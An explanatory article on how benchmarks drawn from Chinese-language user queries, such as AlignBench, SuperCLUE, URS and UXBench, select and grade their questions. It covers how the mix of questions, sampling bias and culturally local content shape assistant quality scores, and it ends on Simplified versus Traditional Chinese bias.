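# Benchmarks built from Chinese-language user queries: what they cover and how that affects measured assistant quality

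## What does a quality score on Chinese user queries measure?

A benchmark for AI assistants is a standard test in which researchers put the same questions to several assistants, grade the replies and publish an average score for each assistant. The best-known benchmarks for everyday, open-ended help consist mostly of English questions. Since 2023, teams in China have built others from user queries, which are messages people typed to an assistant, mostly in Mandarin and often about life in China. An assistant's average on one of these benchmarks can differ greatly from its average on an English one, and readers can't tell why from the two averages alone.

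For *A User-Centric Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) asked 712 people in 23 countries for examples of their conversations with AI assistants. One person had asked, in Chinese, for help with a WeChat message to a boss on the eve of the Spring Festival, for the Year of the Dragon 2024. Another had typed "Funny birthday message" in English. Both wanted a short greeting, but a harmless joke is enough for the birthday, while the New Year message calls for the season's stock phrases, perhaps some play on the word for dragon, and the degree of deference that a Chinese boss expects. Suppose one assistant answers both, and a grader using a scale of 1 to 10 gives the birthday message an 8 and the New Year message a 6. The assistant could know too little about the festival or write stiff Chinese, or the grader could mark that kind of message harder, and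 we can't tell which from the grades alone.

The example has the four parts of any assistant benchmark: questions, answers, a grader and an average. Someone has selected the questions, usually from a far larger pool. The answers are usually single replies, so the user can't object or clarify. Wang and colleagues point out that this can count against an assistant that sensibly asks for more detail. Replies also vary from one attempt to the next. When Wang and colleagues graded new answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 against its earlier ones, whose score was set at 8, the new ones averaged 8.16.

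The average depends on the mix of questions as well as on the assistant. Call a question culturally sensitive if its right or best answer depends on knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. If such questions make up a share p of the test, and an assistant averages C on them and G on the rest, then

score = p × C + (1 − p) × G.

A hypothetical assistant that averages 6 on culturally sensitive questions and 8 on the others would score 7.8 overall if one question in ten were culturally sensitive, and 7.0 if half were. A second assistant that averages 7.5 on both kinds would outscore the first only if more than a quarter of the questions were culturally sensitive. Which assistant ranks higher therefore depends partly on the benchmark's mix of questions.

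### Language, content and population

People use "Chinese benchmark" to mean a test in Chinese, a test about China, or a test of what users in China want. The WeChat query fits all three descriptions, which makes them easy to confuse, but each property can change without the others changing.

When someone in Hangzhou types an algebra problem in Mandarin, the language and the sender are Chinese, but nothing in the answer depends on China. The Chinese half of Wang and colleagues' collection includes ordinary requests like this, such as one for quick ways to improve English listening and one for three slogans for a fresh-food supermarket.

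The same person might ask in English how much notice an employee in Shenzhen must give before resigning. Whatever the language of the question, the answer comes from Chinese labour law, which normally requires 30 days' written notice. An assistant could get this wrong even if it had no weakness in Chinese. Wang and colleagues' English queries include one of this kind, a request for tourist destinations in Chengdu.

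Population is the property that may not show in a query's text at all. A Mandarin speaker in Malaysia and one in Guangzhou may use exactly the same words to ask how to file a tax return, but the right answers differ because the speakers deal with different tax authorities. A grader who sees only the question has to guess where the sender lives.

Language is a poor stand-in for market, meaning the users an assistant serves in one country or region. Of 994 Chinese-language reports in Wang and colleagues' survey, 818 concerned ChatGPT, an American product, and only 61 concerned ERNIE Bot, made by the Chinese company Baidu. A test drawn from a Chinese assistant's logs would contain none of those ChatGPT conversations. It would cover only that product's users, who may differ from other Mandarin speakers in what they ask and what they like.

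### How graders grade

In pointwise grading, the grader scores one answer on its own, either with a mark out of ten or as good or bad. In pairwise grading, the grader sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Pairwise grading doesn't require the grader to keep a fixed standard in mind, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of assistants. Comparing 20 assistants with one another takes 190 pairs for every question. Test builders often avoid this by comparing each assistant with one fixed baseline model.

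Researchers use the labels "pairwise" and "pointwise" loosely. Wang and colleagues gave their grader a reference answer worth 8 points, asked for a mark from 1 to 10, and called the method pairwise. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2023) used nearly the same method in *AlignBench* and called it pointwise.

The grader can be a model instead of a person. An LLM judge is a language model that grades other models' answers by following written instructions. A reward model is trained on past answers and people's feedback on them to predict whether people will like a new answer. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model that gives each answer a number between 0 and 1. It counts answers at 0.5 or above as good and publishes the percentage of good answers as the score. Both kinds of automatic grader can favour some assistants for reasons that users do not share.

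An arena leaves the grading to its visitors. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any prompt, two unnamed models reply side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the names afterwards. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for contests. It assigns each AI model a strength, and the chance that a model of strength a beats one of strength b is

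1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Equal strengths give a 50% chance, and a lead of one unit gives about 73%. The calculation finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, and their order is the ranking.

Whether a grade is absolute or relative matters when comparing scores across groups of users. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that did not change during that period. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Voters had become harder to satisfy without changing their minds about which model was better. The study compared periods, so it is not direct evidence about countries, but the same caution seems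 right for markets, because 60% approval from users in one country may not mean the same quality as 60% from users in another.

### The English tests used for comparison

Comparisons with Chinese user queries rely mainly on four English-centred benchmarks.

| Test | Number of questions | Origin of the questions | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 500 | English prompts from Chatbot Arena | LLM judge, pairwise against one baseline model |
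| WildBench | 1,024 | English conversations between users and ChatGPT | LLM judge, both pairwise against three baseline models and pointwise from 1 to 10 |
| AlpacaEval | 805 | Existing datasets and synthetic questions | LLM judge, pairwise against one reference model |
| Chatbot Arena | No fixed set | Whatever visitors type | Visitors' votes, pairwise |

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. They removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and everything that was not in English. They then had a GPT-4 model check each remaining prompt for seven qualities, including specificity and domain knowledge, and discarded any prompt with fewer than six. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WildBench*, report that coding and debugging make up more than 57% of the resulting benchmark. They drew their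 own test from a collection of a million conversations, also removing the non-English ones, and tried to keep the mix of tasks close to that of the original conversations.

AlpacaEval's questions are easier and more about everyday life. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), its designers chose them to represent what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot. Lin and colleagues found that it includes more than 20 requests for recipes, that only 6% of it is coding, and that some questions are as simple as asking for the capital of Australia. A model's score is the share of questions on which the judge picks its answer over the reference model's. English tests therefore differ a great deal, and a gap between scores on a Chinese test and on Arena-Hard may have more to do with how much programming each test contains than with the queries being Chinese.

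Chatbot Arena opened in 2023, and its visitors had cast over 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). The site was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena, as in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). It accepts any language, but in January 2024 Chiang and colleagues counted 77% of its conversations in English and 5% in Chinese. The site also publishes separate rankings by prompt language, but these can be based on few votes. On the French page of LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), the top model had 179 votes, and its true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 38. The language filter also sorts only prompts, so it doesn't identify which market the users belong to.

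The claim that the other three tests reflect human taste also depends on Arena. Li and colleagues took Arena's English-only ranking as their standard of human preference, and Lin and colleagues checked WildBench against Arena ratings. *RainbowPO* reports that correcting AlpacaEval for answer length raised its agreement with Arena's ranking from 0.93 to 0.98 on Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. Agreement among the English tests therefore doesn't amount to four independent results, because their designers checked them against much the same voters, most of whom typed in English.

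### Why Chinese exam tests left the question open

China already had large Chinese-language benchmarks. C-Eval has 13,948 multiple-choice questions in 52 disciplines, at levels that *WisdomBot* (2025) lists as middle school, high school, college and vocational. CMMLU has 11,528 questions from exams and textbooks. On both, a model earns a point by choosing the correct option. This is an easy way to test knowledge of what Chinese schools and universities teach, and it doesn't require judging style. But it doesn't measure most of what makes a New Year message good or bad: its tone, its length, and whether the sender could use it without rewriting it.

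Liu and colleagues made this objection in 2023. They argued that exam tests hardly measure whether a model does what its user intended. They also argued that such tests are poor at distinguishing aligned models, which are trained to follow instructions and suit human preferences, from base models, which have only learned to continue a text. Results in *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024) partly support this. On C-Eval's test questions, with five worked examples in the prompt, the base version of Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, scored 50.3% and the instruction-trained version scored 50.7%. Without the examples, the gap was wider, at 46.1% against 48.7%, but still small compared with the difference a user would notice. A base model asked for a message to the boss may return a list of similar requests.

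User complaints also suggest that quality depends on more than exam knowledge. Among 1,000 answers that had drawn negative feedback on a Chinese assistant, Hong and colleagues attributed 34.3% to verbosity or repetition and 11.0% to factual error. A multiple-choice exam cannot detect verbosity. Liu and colleagues instead graded full written answers to queries that people had sent to ChatGLM, a Chinese assistant.

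## How are these benchmarks built from user traffic?

A popular assistant can receive millions of messages a day, while a benchmark usually includes a few thousand at most. Any rule for choosing among them excludes some users and queries more often than others. The New Year message to the boss could end up in a benchmark because a researcher found it clear and difficult, it filled a quota for writing tasks, its sender remembered it when a survey arrived, or its sender disliked the answer. Each of the four main benchmarks that use Chinese queries selects them in one of these ways, and they would probably collect quite different questions from the same population.

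### Keeping the hard questions

Researchers at Zhipu AI, which runs ChatGLM, built AlignBench in 2023 with colleagues at Tsinghua and other universities. They took queries from ChatGLM's online chat service and added challenging problems that researchers provided. In their description of the selection, Liu and colleagues don't say how many queries came from each source, so the share that came from users is unknown.

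Each query had to meet three criteria. It had to be task-oriented, meaning that it told the model to do something specific. This excluded small talk, and with it many of the people who use an assistant mainly for company. It also had to be clear and fluent, which excluded half-sentences, typing errors and questions that make sense only after several earlier messages. Finally, it had to be hard for most models, which excluded everyday requests that assistants already handled well.

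Each remaining query needed a reference answer to guide the grader. In a trial, annotators struggled to write these answers from scratch because the questions were difficult. GPT-4 therefore wrote the drafts, and people checked and corrected them.

A second filter selected for difficulty. GPT-3.5-turbo, ChatGLM and SparkDesk (an assistant from the Chinese company iFLYTEK) answered every query, and GPT-4 scored their answers. The researchers discarded the half of the queries with the highest average scores. This left 683, so about 1,370 must have reached this step. A query with scores of 9, 8 and 7 (an average of 8) would probably be removed, while one with scores of 9, 3 and 3 (an average of 5) would probably stay, even though one model had answered it very well. Three acceptable greetings would have been enough to remove the New Year message.

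AlignBench kept its questions partly because GPT-3.5-turbo, ChatGLM and SparkDesk did badly on them, so those three should score somewhat lower on it than equally good models that were not used in the filtering. The size of the effect is hard to estimate without scores on the discarded half of the questions.

GPT-4 grades each answer using the query and the reference answer. It writes an analysis, marks the answer on several criteria and gives a final mark. The criteria depend on the type of query. For mathematics they are correctness, user satisfaction, logical coherence and completeness. For writing, creativity and richness replace completeness. The reference is fixed at 8 out of 10, and the instructions explain how an answer must compare with it to earn a mark in each range. Liu and colleagues fixed the reference's score because GPT-4 otherwise gave 9s and 10s more often than human graders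 did. They chose pointwise grading, which scores each answer separately, partly to reduce cost and partly because a judge comparing two answers can favour one for the order in which it appears.

They also set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to 0.1 for factual and reasoning questions and 0.7 for writing, advice and role play. Messages to an ordinary chat service don't come with labels showing which setting to use. Wang and colleagues left every model at its default temperature for this reason, so their scores should be a little closer to what a user of the service would get.

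AlignBench's selection also affects later tests that reuse its questions. *Cheems* (2025) describes a benchmark for Chinese reward models that takes prompts from AlignBench and seven other public datasets, and adds real user instructions as a separate check. The prompts taken from AlignBench exclude any query that AlignBench's filters removed in 2023.

### Giving every kind of query the same weight

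Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) built *SuperCLUE* starting from an arena called the LangYa Leaderboard. From 15 May 2023, visitors cast about 9,900 votes there on pairs of unnamed models. People who compare chatbots on such a site are probably more interested in the technology than the average user, and some of their queries must have been attempts to get a model to make a mistake. The arena also lacked Baidu's ERNIE Bot, 360 Brain and SparkDesk, because Xu and colleagues didn't have enough access to them.

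The votes make up CArena, the first of SuperCLUE's three parts. For the second, OPEN, the researchers sorted the queries into ten categories, including small talk, code generation, calculation and safety. People labelled 300 queries by hand to train a classifier, which labelled the rest, and four reviewers then corrected its labels. OPEN has 30 single questions in each category, each with a follow-up, which makes 600 questions in all. The questions had to match real queries in format or content, but did not have to use the visitors' exact words. The researchers wrote the follow-ups by guessing what a user would say next.

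The equal quotas change the mix of queries. If 30% of visitors' queries were small talk and 2% were calculations, each would still make up 10% of OPEN, so a model that was good at arithmetic but dull in conversation would look better on OPEN than it did to the visitors. But the quotas also guarantee enough questions to draw some conclusions about rare categories, while a random sample of 300 might include very few of them.

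The third part, CLOSE, consists of multiple-choice versions of the single-turn questions in OPEN. GPT-3.5 wrote them with four options each, and human reviewers corrected them. The two formats are scored differently. A model's score on CLOSE is the share of questions it answers correctly. On OPEN, GPT-4 compares each of the model's answers with ChatGPT's, and the score is the share of wins and ties.

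Xu and colleagues checked whether scores on their rewritten questions still tracked visitors' preferences in the arena. They used Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line and has a maximum of 1. The correlation with the arena results was 0.80 for CLOSE, 0.87 for single questions from OPEN and 0.90 for the follow-ups. Recalculating these figures from the published scores shows that they rest on only five models, so they support the method less strongly than they appear to. The same results table also has arena scores for Anthropic's Claude-instant and the open model RWKV, and including them lowers the correlation for the follow-ups from 0.90 to 0.69. This is mainly because of RWKV, which won or tied 80% of its arena contests but only 7% of its comparisons on the follow-up questions. Part of that gap may come from the opponents, since the arena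 paired RWKV with various models and OPEN always paired it with ChatGPT.

### Asking people for their conversations

Wang and colleagues built their dataset, User Reported Scenarios (URS), from a questionnaire rather than logs. The questionnaire, in English and Chinese, asked people to paste in five to ten real conversations with assistants. For each one, participants named the assistant, chose their purpose from a list, and rated the difficulty of the task and their satisfaction with the answer. The stated purpose determines the grading criteria, so a request for film titles can be graded as research or leisure without guessing which the user meant.

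The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take surveys, and through posts on X and WeChat Moments. A WeChat Moments post mainly reaches the poster's contacts, so the Chinese respondents may have come disproportionately from the researchers' own circles. The questionnaire also warned participants that their conversations might become public and asked them to leave out personal information, which would have discouraged them from submitting questions about private matters such as a divorce or a rash. Memory also affected what they submitted, since people are more likely to recall a striking exchange than a routine translation.

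If all 712 participants had supplied the minimum of five conversations, the researchers would have received 3,560. The dataset has 1,846 cases, about 2.6 per person, and 832 of them are in Chinese. The researchers removed badly formatted entries and repeats by the same person, and outside reviewers removed low-quality cases. The dataset includes only the first valid question from each conversation. To score models, the researchers used 1,031 cases that people had examined.

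URS did not filter questions for difficulty, and it includes easy ones that AlignBench would probably have discarded. For example, one Chinese participant asked for the lunar-calendar date of Major Snow, one of the traditional divisions of the solar year, and another wanted a television series to watch over dinner.

Wang and colleagues defend surveys by arguing that logs from one assistant are also biased, because people may lack access to some assistants and use different ones for different tasks. They concede that their recruitment was not random but argue that it comes closer to real use than a single company's logs. This is doubtful for the Chinese half, because most of those reports concerned ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not offer in mainland China. These respondents either lived elsewhere or had bypassed the restriction, and neither group is typical of people who use Chinese assistants.

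### Logs from single-purpose services

Several recent Chinese datasets come from services with a narrower purpose than a general assistant. The service determines most of the subject matter, and researchers then tend to keep the queries they can grade.

*Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026), for example, starts with 307,706 Chinese search queries from an existing dataset and keeps the 22,052 that have a yes-or-no answer. Removing matters of opinion and questions with uncertain evidence leaves 12,165, about 4% of the original number. This filtering makes grading simple, but it excludes queries such as the name of an illness, typed by someone hoping for an overview.

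Medical experts selected the questions for *MRAG* (2026), a biomedical benchmark. Its Chinese long-answer part began as 1,943 queries from users of an online consultation platform who had agreed to share them. Fifteen experts from China, working in groups of three, reviewed the queries and kept 1,253. One condition was that answering the question took more than a single medical fact. The search dataset instead favours questions with short, definite answers, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other with the same medical knowledge.

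*MobilityBench* (2026) uses six months of anonymised route queries, including spoken ones, from the Chinese map service AMap. Each case must be a self-contained request that a model can solve with map tools, without asking the user for clarification. "Drive from Tiananmen Square to Capital International Airport" qualifies, but "Take me to the place we went last week" presumably would not, even though users might well make such a request.

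### Starting from likes and dislikes

UXBench also uses one product's logs, but the product is a general assistant. In the paper, Hong and colleagues describe it only as a mainstream Chinese assistant that people use for chat, role play and factual questions, but on the project page they identify it as Tencent's Yuanbao. Most of them belong to Tencent's Yuanbao team. The benchmark includes only users who had joined a voluntary programme that allows the use of their logs for research and service improvement. People with private questions seem less likely to have joined.

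The test conversations date from January to March 2026. This period includes the Spring Festival, on 17 February, but not the university entrance exam in June, so New Year messages are probably overrepresented and questions about the exam underrepresented. Hong and colleagues plan to keep updating the benchmark, which could make its seasonal coverage more even over time.

To find answers that had disappointed users, the researchers first looked at clicks on the like and dislike buttons. People rarely press these buttons, so the researchers also searched 40,000 randomly chosen sessions for other signs of dissatisfaction.

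| Sign of dissatisfaction | Number found | Share of all signs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the query | 10,337 | 63.4% |
| Rephrasing the query | 4,773 | 29.3% |
| Skimming the answer | 756 | 4.6% |
| Complaining | 199 | 1.2% |
| Dismissing the answer | 187 | 1.1% |
| Pressing "dislike" | 65 | 0.4% |

Dislikes are therefore a tiny part of the evidence, about one for every 615 sessions. The other signs are more common but harder to interpret. A user who repeats a request may be annoyed, or may just want a second version of a poem.

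The rule for skimming is a measure of reading speed:

gap ratio = (time of the user's next message − time the answer finished) / length of the answer.

Suppose an answer has 800 characters and the user sends another message 8 seconds after it finishes. The ratio is 0.01 seconds per character, or 100 characters a second, so the user can't have read the whole answer. A pause of 160 seconds would give a ratio of 0.2, which is consistent with careful reading. But a user who finds what they need in the first line and moves on also gets a low ratio. Because the pause is divided by the answer's length, the same pause gives a lower ratio after a longer answer, so the rule will tend to flag long answers, including some that served the user well.

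Apart from the button press, these signs mostly depend on the user sending another message, so someone who gives up after a bad answer usually leaves none. This could be common. In a separate sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that more than 83% of the conversations ended immediately after a poor attempt to fix the problem.

It is unclear how much the inferred signs influenced the final selection. Hong and colleagues describe them in the paper as a complement to the buttons, but on the project page they describe the starting pool as 71,584 conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down (38,331 dislikes and 33,253 likes). The first stage of processing reduced this pool to about 48,600 conversations, and the later stages reduced it to 7,400 test cases, roughly a tenth of the original number.

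Some of these losses come from cleaning. Software removes personal details, and a filter then removes conversations with sexual, violent or otherwise harmful content. UXBench therefore doesn't test how an assistant handles dangerous requests. If the filter is strict, it may also have removed ordinary questions about sexual health or domestic violence.

Language models (versions of DeepSeek and Tencent's Hunyuan) do much of the remaining selection. One model proposes cases in which the assistant failed. Another scores each case from 1 to 5 on completeness, credibility, representativeness, severity and signal fidelity (roughly, how well the user's reaction fits the supposed failure). A case stays only if its average score is at least 4 and no score is below 3.

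If that score of 2 is for severity, the benchmark loses a case of minor irritation, and minor irritations may be most of what users experience. If it is for signal fidelity, the model could not connect the user's reaction to anything in the conversation. The user may have pressed the button by accident, or may have disliked something the model missed, such as a tone that was slightly too formal. Hong and colleagues found that language models overlook many of the answers that users dislike, so using models to select cases could remove some of the most informative ones.

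The quality checks do not settle how reliable the feedback labels are. Hong and colleagues had a separate language model rate the cases for one task, and it rated 98.5% of the disliked cases and 99.8% of the liked ones as high quality. They also asked three people with experience in Chinese call centres to guess the users' feedback on 50 cases each, half of them liked and half disliked. Their guesses were right 68%, 74% and 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The labels clearly carry some information, but the human result is a better guide to their reliability than the model's near-perfect ratings. Each dislike records one user's reaction on one occasion, and another user might have been content with the same answer.

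The 7,400 cases form three tasks:

- **UX Judge** has 1,000 answers that users liked and 1,000 that they disliked. The model has to predict which are which.
- **UX Eval** has 4,900 queries. The original answer to every one of them drew a dislike. The model writes a new answer, and the benchmark's reward model grades it.
- **UX Recovery** has 500 conversations in which the user has complained. The model sees the failed answer and the complaint, and writes a reply to repair the damage.

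About 72% of the UX Eval cases include earlier messages, and the average conversation has 5.2 turns. UXBench keeps context that URS removes. The earlier replies came from Yuanbao, though, so a model has to continue from replies that are written in another assistant's style and may contain its mistakes.

Like AlignBench, UX Eval puts some models at a disadvantage through its choice of queries. Every query is included because Yuanbao's answer disappointed someone. A model that answers much as Yuanbao did will tend to repeat the failure, while a model with different weaknesses doesn't have this disadvantage. The task never includes queries that Yuanbao answered well and the other model would have answered badly, so UX Eval alone can't show that the other model is better overall.

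### Does UXBench reflect real use?

Hong and colleagues write that UXBench "closely reflects real user distributions". They reason that its mix of scenarios must resemble real use because they sampled the data randomly from the logs.

The pool of 71,584 sessions can't be a random sample of all conversations. At one dislike per 615 sessions, a random sample of that size would contain about 116 dislikes, but the pool has 38,331. They may mean that they sampled randomly from conversations with feedback. But only a small minority of users give feedback, and 6,400 of the 7,400 finished cases involve a dissatisfied user. Hong and colleagues acknowledge part of this by describing UX Eval as deliberately skewed towards hard cases. A model's score therefore estimates how often it would satisfy the grader where Yuanbao had failed, not the percentage of users it would satisfy.

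The claim could still be true of subject matter. For that, users would have to dislike answers at the same rate in every scenario, and the filters would have to remove the same proportion from each. Suppose medical questions make up 10% of traffic and draw dislikes three times as often as everything else. Their share of the disliked conversations would be

(0.10 × 3) / (0.10 × 3 + 0.90 × 1) = 25%.

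Equal rates seem unlikely, because Hong and colleagues report that difficulty varies between scenarios and that models persistently struggle with emotionally sensitive conversations. They could test the claim by comparing the mix of scenarios in their 40,000 random sessions with that in the benchmark. Even a close match would show only that UXBench represents Yuanbao's volunteers in early 2026.

The other benchmarks are not random samples of Chinese use either. AlignBench began with one assistant's users, SuperCLUE with one website's visitors, and URS with people who answered a survey. Weighting could correct some of the resulting distortion. For SuperCLUE, averaging a model's scores in the ten categories, weighted by each category's share of the arena queries, would undo the equal quotas. Tencent could similarly weight UXBench scores by each scenario's share of Yuanbao's traffic, although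 every UX Eval question would still be one that Yuanbao had answered badly. But weighting can't restore queries that had no chance of selection, such as the easier half of AlignBench's candidates or anything typed by a Yuanbao user who hadn't agreed to share their logs.

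## What do the queries cover, and what do they leave out?

A test written entirely in Chinese may contain few questions about China. How much local knowledge can raise or lower a score depends on the share of culturally sensitive questions (p in the formula above). AlignBench's categories allow a rough estimate of p, but UXBench's do not.

### How much of AlignBench is about China?

Liu and colleagues sorted AlignBench's 683 questions into eight categories.

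| Category | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Professional knowledge | 124 | 18.2% |
| Task-oriented role play | 116 | 17.0% |
| Mathematics | 112 | 16.4% |
| Logical reasoning | 92 | 13.5% |
| Writing | 75 | 11.0% |
| Fundamental language ability | 68 | 10.0% |
| Advanced Chinese understanding | 58 | 8.5% |
| Open-ended questions | 38 | 5.6% |

Only the "advanced Chinese understanding" category, which covers Chinese culture, characters and history, is specifically about China. Mathematics and logic together have 204 of the 683 questions, or 30% of the test. In a plain average over all questions, a model that improved by a full point on every question in the Chinese category would gain less than 0.1 points overall, while an improvement of half a point on every mathematics and logic question would add 0.15.

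The 8.5% is surprisingly low, because Liu and colleagues write that a large percentage of real queries concern Chinese culture, characters and history. The difficulty filter probably doesn't explain this. It removes easy questions, and they write that even GPT-4 would fail questions on these topics without deliberate training in Chinese, so the filter should have kept most of them.

A likelier explanation is that each question has only one category, so a request for a classical poem may count as writing. The professional knowledge category includes law and history as well as physics and music, and a legal question typed into ChatGLM is probably about Chinese law. The open-ended category includes questions about work, study and travel, and much of that advice depends on where the user lives.

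The true share is therefore probably above 8.5%. If a quarter of the 199 questions on writing and professional knowledge also needed knowledge of China, the total would be about 108 questions, or 16%. The share would be 70% if every question outside mathematics and logic needed it, but the real figure must be far lower.

### What makes a query local?

Some queries are local because the answer depends on Chinese institutions. A student may ask which universities would accept a score of 580 on the gaokao, the national entrance exam. The answer depends on the student's province and the year, because universities set separate quotas for each province and the cut-off scores change every year. An employee with a two-year contract may ask whether a three-month probation is normal. Three months may be normal elsewhere, but Chinese law allows at most two for a contract of that length.

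Medicine and public services also differ in China. Patients often book a hospital specialist directly, so someone with dizziness may want to know which department to choose, and advice to see a family doctor would not help much. The rules for withdrawing money from a housing provident fund, a compulsory savings scheme for employees, vary by city, so a model's answer could match the national rules and still be wrong for the user's city.

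Other queries are local because of their language. The idiom "draw a snake and add feet" means to spoil something by adding to it, which a literal translation doesn't make obvious. A seven-character regulated quatrain has four lines of seven characters and must follow rules about rhyme and tone. A model can easily write one with the right length but the wrong tones. The online slang term "yyds" is high praise and comes from the initials of a Chinese phrase meaning "eternal god". Slang like this dates quickly, so a test from 2023 is a poor guide to whether a model understands 2026 slang.

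Local queries are hardest to spot when they don't mention China. Hong and colleagues quote a UXBench reply that gives the normal weight of an 11-year-old girl as about 31 to 44 kg. The right range depends partly on which country's growth chart the model uses, but a search for Chinese place names or institutions would miss the question.

### What is in UXBench?

UXBench covers 8 scenarios and 83 domains. Hong and colleagues describe it as grounded mainly in Chinese-language interactions and "Chinese-specific domains", but they do not report in the paper or on the project page what share of the queries requires knowledge of China.

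The number of domains can't replace that figure, because most domains include both local and general questions. Medical questions, for example, include what causes a fever and how to claim treatment costs from a city's health insurance. Each domain also has few queries. If the 4,900 queries in UX Eval were spread evenly, each domain would have about 59, and a domain score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

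Hong and colleagues describe the queries as mostly common questions and small talk, and the average query in UX Eval is only 32 characters long. A message that short has little room for background, so some users probably leave out their city or province even when the answer depends on it.

Claude Opus 4.7 labelled what had gone wrong in the 1,000 disliked answers in UX Judge, and people checked the resulting groups. Besides the verbosity and factual errors mentioned earlier, the common problems were incomplete answers (24.8%), misunderstood intent (11.5%) and unreliable information, such as outdated claims (10.1%). Ignorance of China would most likely appear as factual errors or unreliable information, which together account for about a fifth of the failures.

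That fifth is not an estimate of p, however. Yuanbao is a Chinese product, and it may have included the local facts but buried them in a long answer. A foreign model could fail on the same query because it lacked those facts.

Hong and colleagues could estimate p to within about five percentage points by labelling just 400 randomly chosen queries, assuming the labels are correct.

### How do English query sets compare?

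English queries also depend on local knowledge. For *WildSeek*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) labelled 3,077 information-seeking queries by hand, trained classifiers on them, and applied the classifiers to more than 1.8 million prompts, nearly all in English. One person asked, "When was the first child labor law passed?" The answer is different for Britain and the United States, and the query names neither country. Another asked whether a courthouse wedding makes a later ceremony less special, which assumes a custom familiar in America. When they tested three recent models, the researchers found that assuming an American perspective was among the most frequent failures.

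A fair comparison between UXBench and an English test would need the share of Chinese queries that depend on knowledge of China and the share of English queries that depend on knowledge of the United States or another English-speaking country. A model could do well on the English test partly because its default answers usually fit the country where the user lives.

The prompts came from four collections, which differ greatly in what users asked for. In WildChat, the collection behind WildBench, 56% of prompts asked the model to create or transform content, for example by writing, summarising or translating. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, which consists of conversations from the Chatbot Arena website, requests for information were the largest group, at 42%. They made up 74% of the prompts that about 1,000 people donated in a survey.

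These results also help to explain why more than half of Arena-Hard is coding. Much of that emphasis probably comes from the benchmark's filter, which favoured specific prompts that needed specialist knowledge, rather than from any unusual interest in programming among Arena visitors. Ceron and colleagues found that content creation was generally the second most common purpose, after requests for information. If that holds for LMSYS-Chat-1M, coding can be at most 29% of its prompts. The technical share is somewhat higher than the coding share, because they counted conceptual questions about programming as requests for information.

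AlignBench has no coding category, although its mathematics and logic questions are technical. A model that is unusually good at writing software would score much higher on Arena-Hard as a result, but perhaps hardly any higher on AlignBench.

Ceron and colleagues found that 10.1% of the requests for information concerned moral values and religion, a category that includes personal relationships. Health accounted for 9.1% and money for 7.4%, while politics and law were each around 2%. These figures can't be compared directly with AlignBench, which categorizes questions by the ability they test, so a question about debt could fall under professional knowledge, mathematics or requests for advice.

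### What do people in China use assistants for?

A test could match its own logs perfectly and still poorly represent what people in China ask. The survey by Wang and colleagues is of little help here because its Chinese half is mostly about ChatGPT. Market data cover many more people, but in less detail. 김 (2026), in *中 AI 시장, 실행력 중심으로 전환*, an article in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, reports September 2026 figures from QuestMobile, which measures mobile app use in China.

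QuestMobile counted 1.157 billion users of general AI assistants, 347 million users of AI assistants for everyday life, and 142 million monthly users of AI office tools. These groups must overlap, since they add up to more than China's population. The figures count users by type of app, so they don't show what people ask. For example, someone may use a general assistant to write a work report.

Still, the figures suggest that any benchmark drawn from one general assistant misses some of what people use AI for. When people take office work to a separate office tool, those requests never enter the assistant's logs. UXBench may therefore contain less office work than people in China give to AI, and the same could be true of everyday errands. Researchers would need query topics from several kinds of app to correct for this.

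QuestMobile also found that 546 million people a month used apps built around AI. On average, each person opened these apps 88.2 times and spent 173.5 minutes in them, or about two minutes per visit. Such short visits fit UXBench's short queries better than AlignBench's difficult ones. But there could be a few long visits among the many short ones, and the long ones may matter more to users.

### Simplified and Traditional Chinese

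Mainland China mainly uses Simplified characters, while Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau use Traditional ones. Software can convert most text from one script to the other, but that isn't enough to make a mainland test work for Taiwan, because the two places often use different words. A computer mouse is a *shubiao* on the mainland and a *huashu* in Taiwan, and converting the characters of the first word doesn't produce the second.

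Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Bias*, built SC-TC-Bench to measure how models handle such differences. They tested 11 models between October 2024 and May 2025:

- **Trained mainly on English, by their classification:** GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two sizes of Llama 3, and DeepSeek-R1
- **Trained mainly on Simplified Chinese:** Qwen-1.5, ChatGLM-2 and Baichuan-2
- **Trained mainly on Traditional Chinese:** Breeze and Taiwan-LLM

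The first task uses 110 things that have different names on the mainland and in Taiwan. The model reads a definition in Simplified or Traditional characters and has to reply with a single word. Each model answered every question 15 times. An answer was correct if it was the usual word in the region associated with the script, misaligned if it was the other region's word, and incorrect if it was anything else. A mainland word written in Traditional characters still counted as misaligned.

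Lyu and colleagues called a term misaligned for a model if the model gave the other region's word in at least 3 of the 15 attempts. On average, 37.5 of the 110 terms (34%) were misaligned when the prompts were in Traditional Chinese, compared with 4.4 (4%) when they were in Simplified. All 11 models gave misaligned answers significantly more often in Traditional Chinese, including the two developed for it. Ten also gave significantly fewer correct answers in Traditional Chinese, and only Breeze did about equally well in both scripts.

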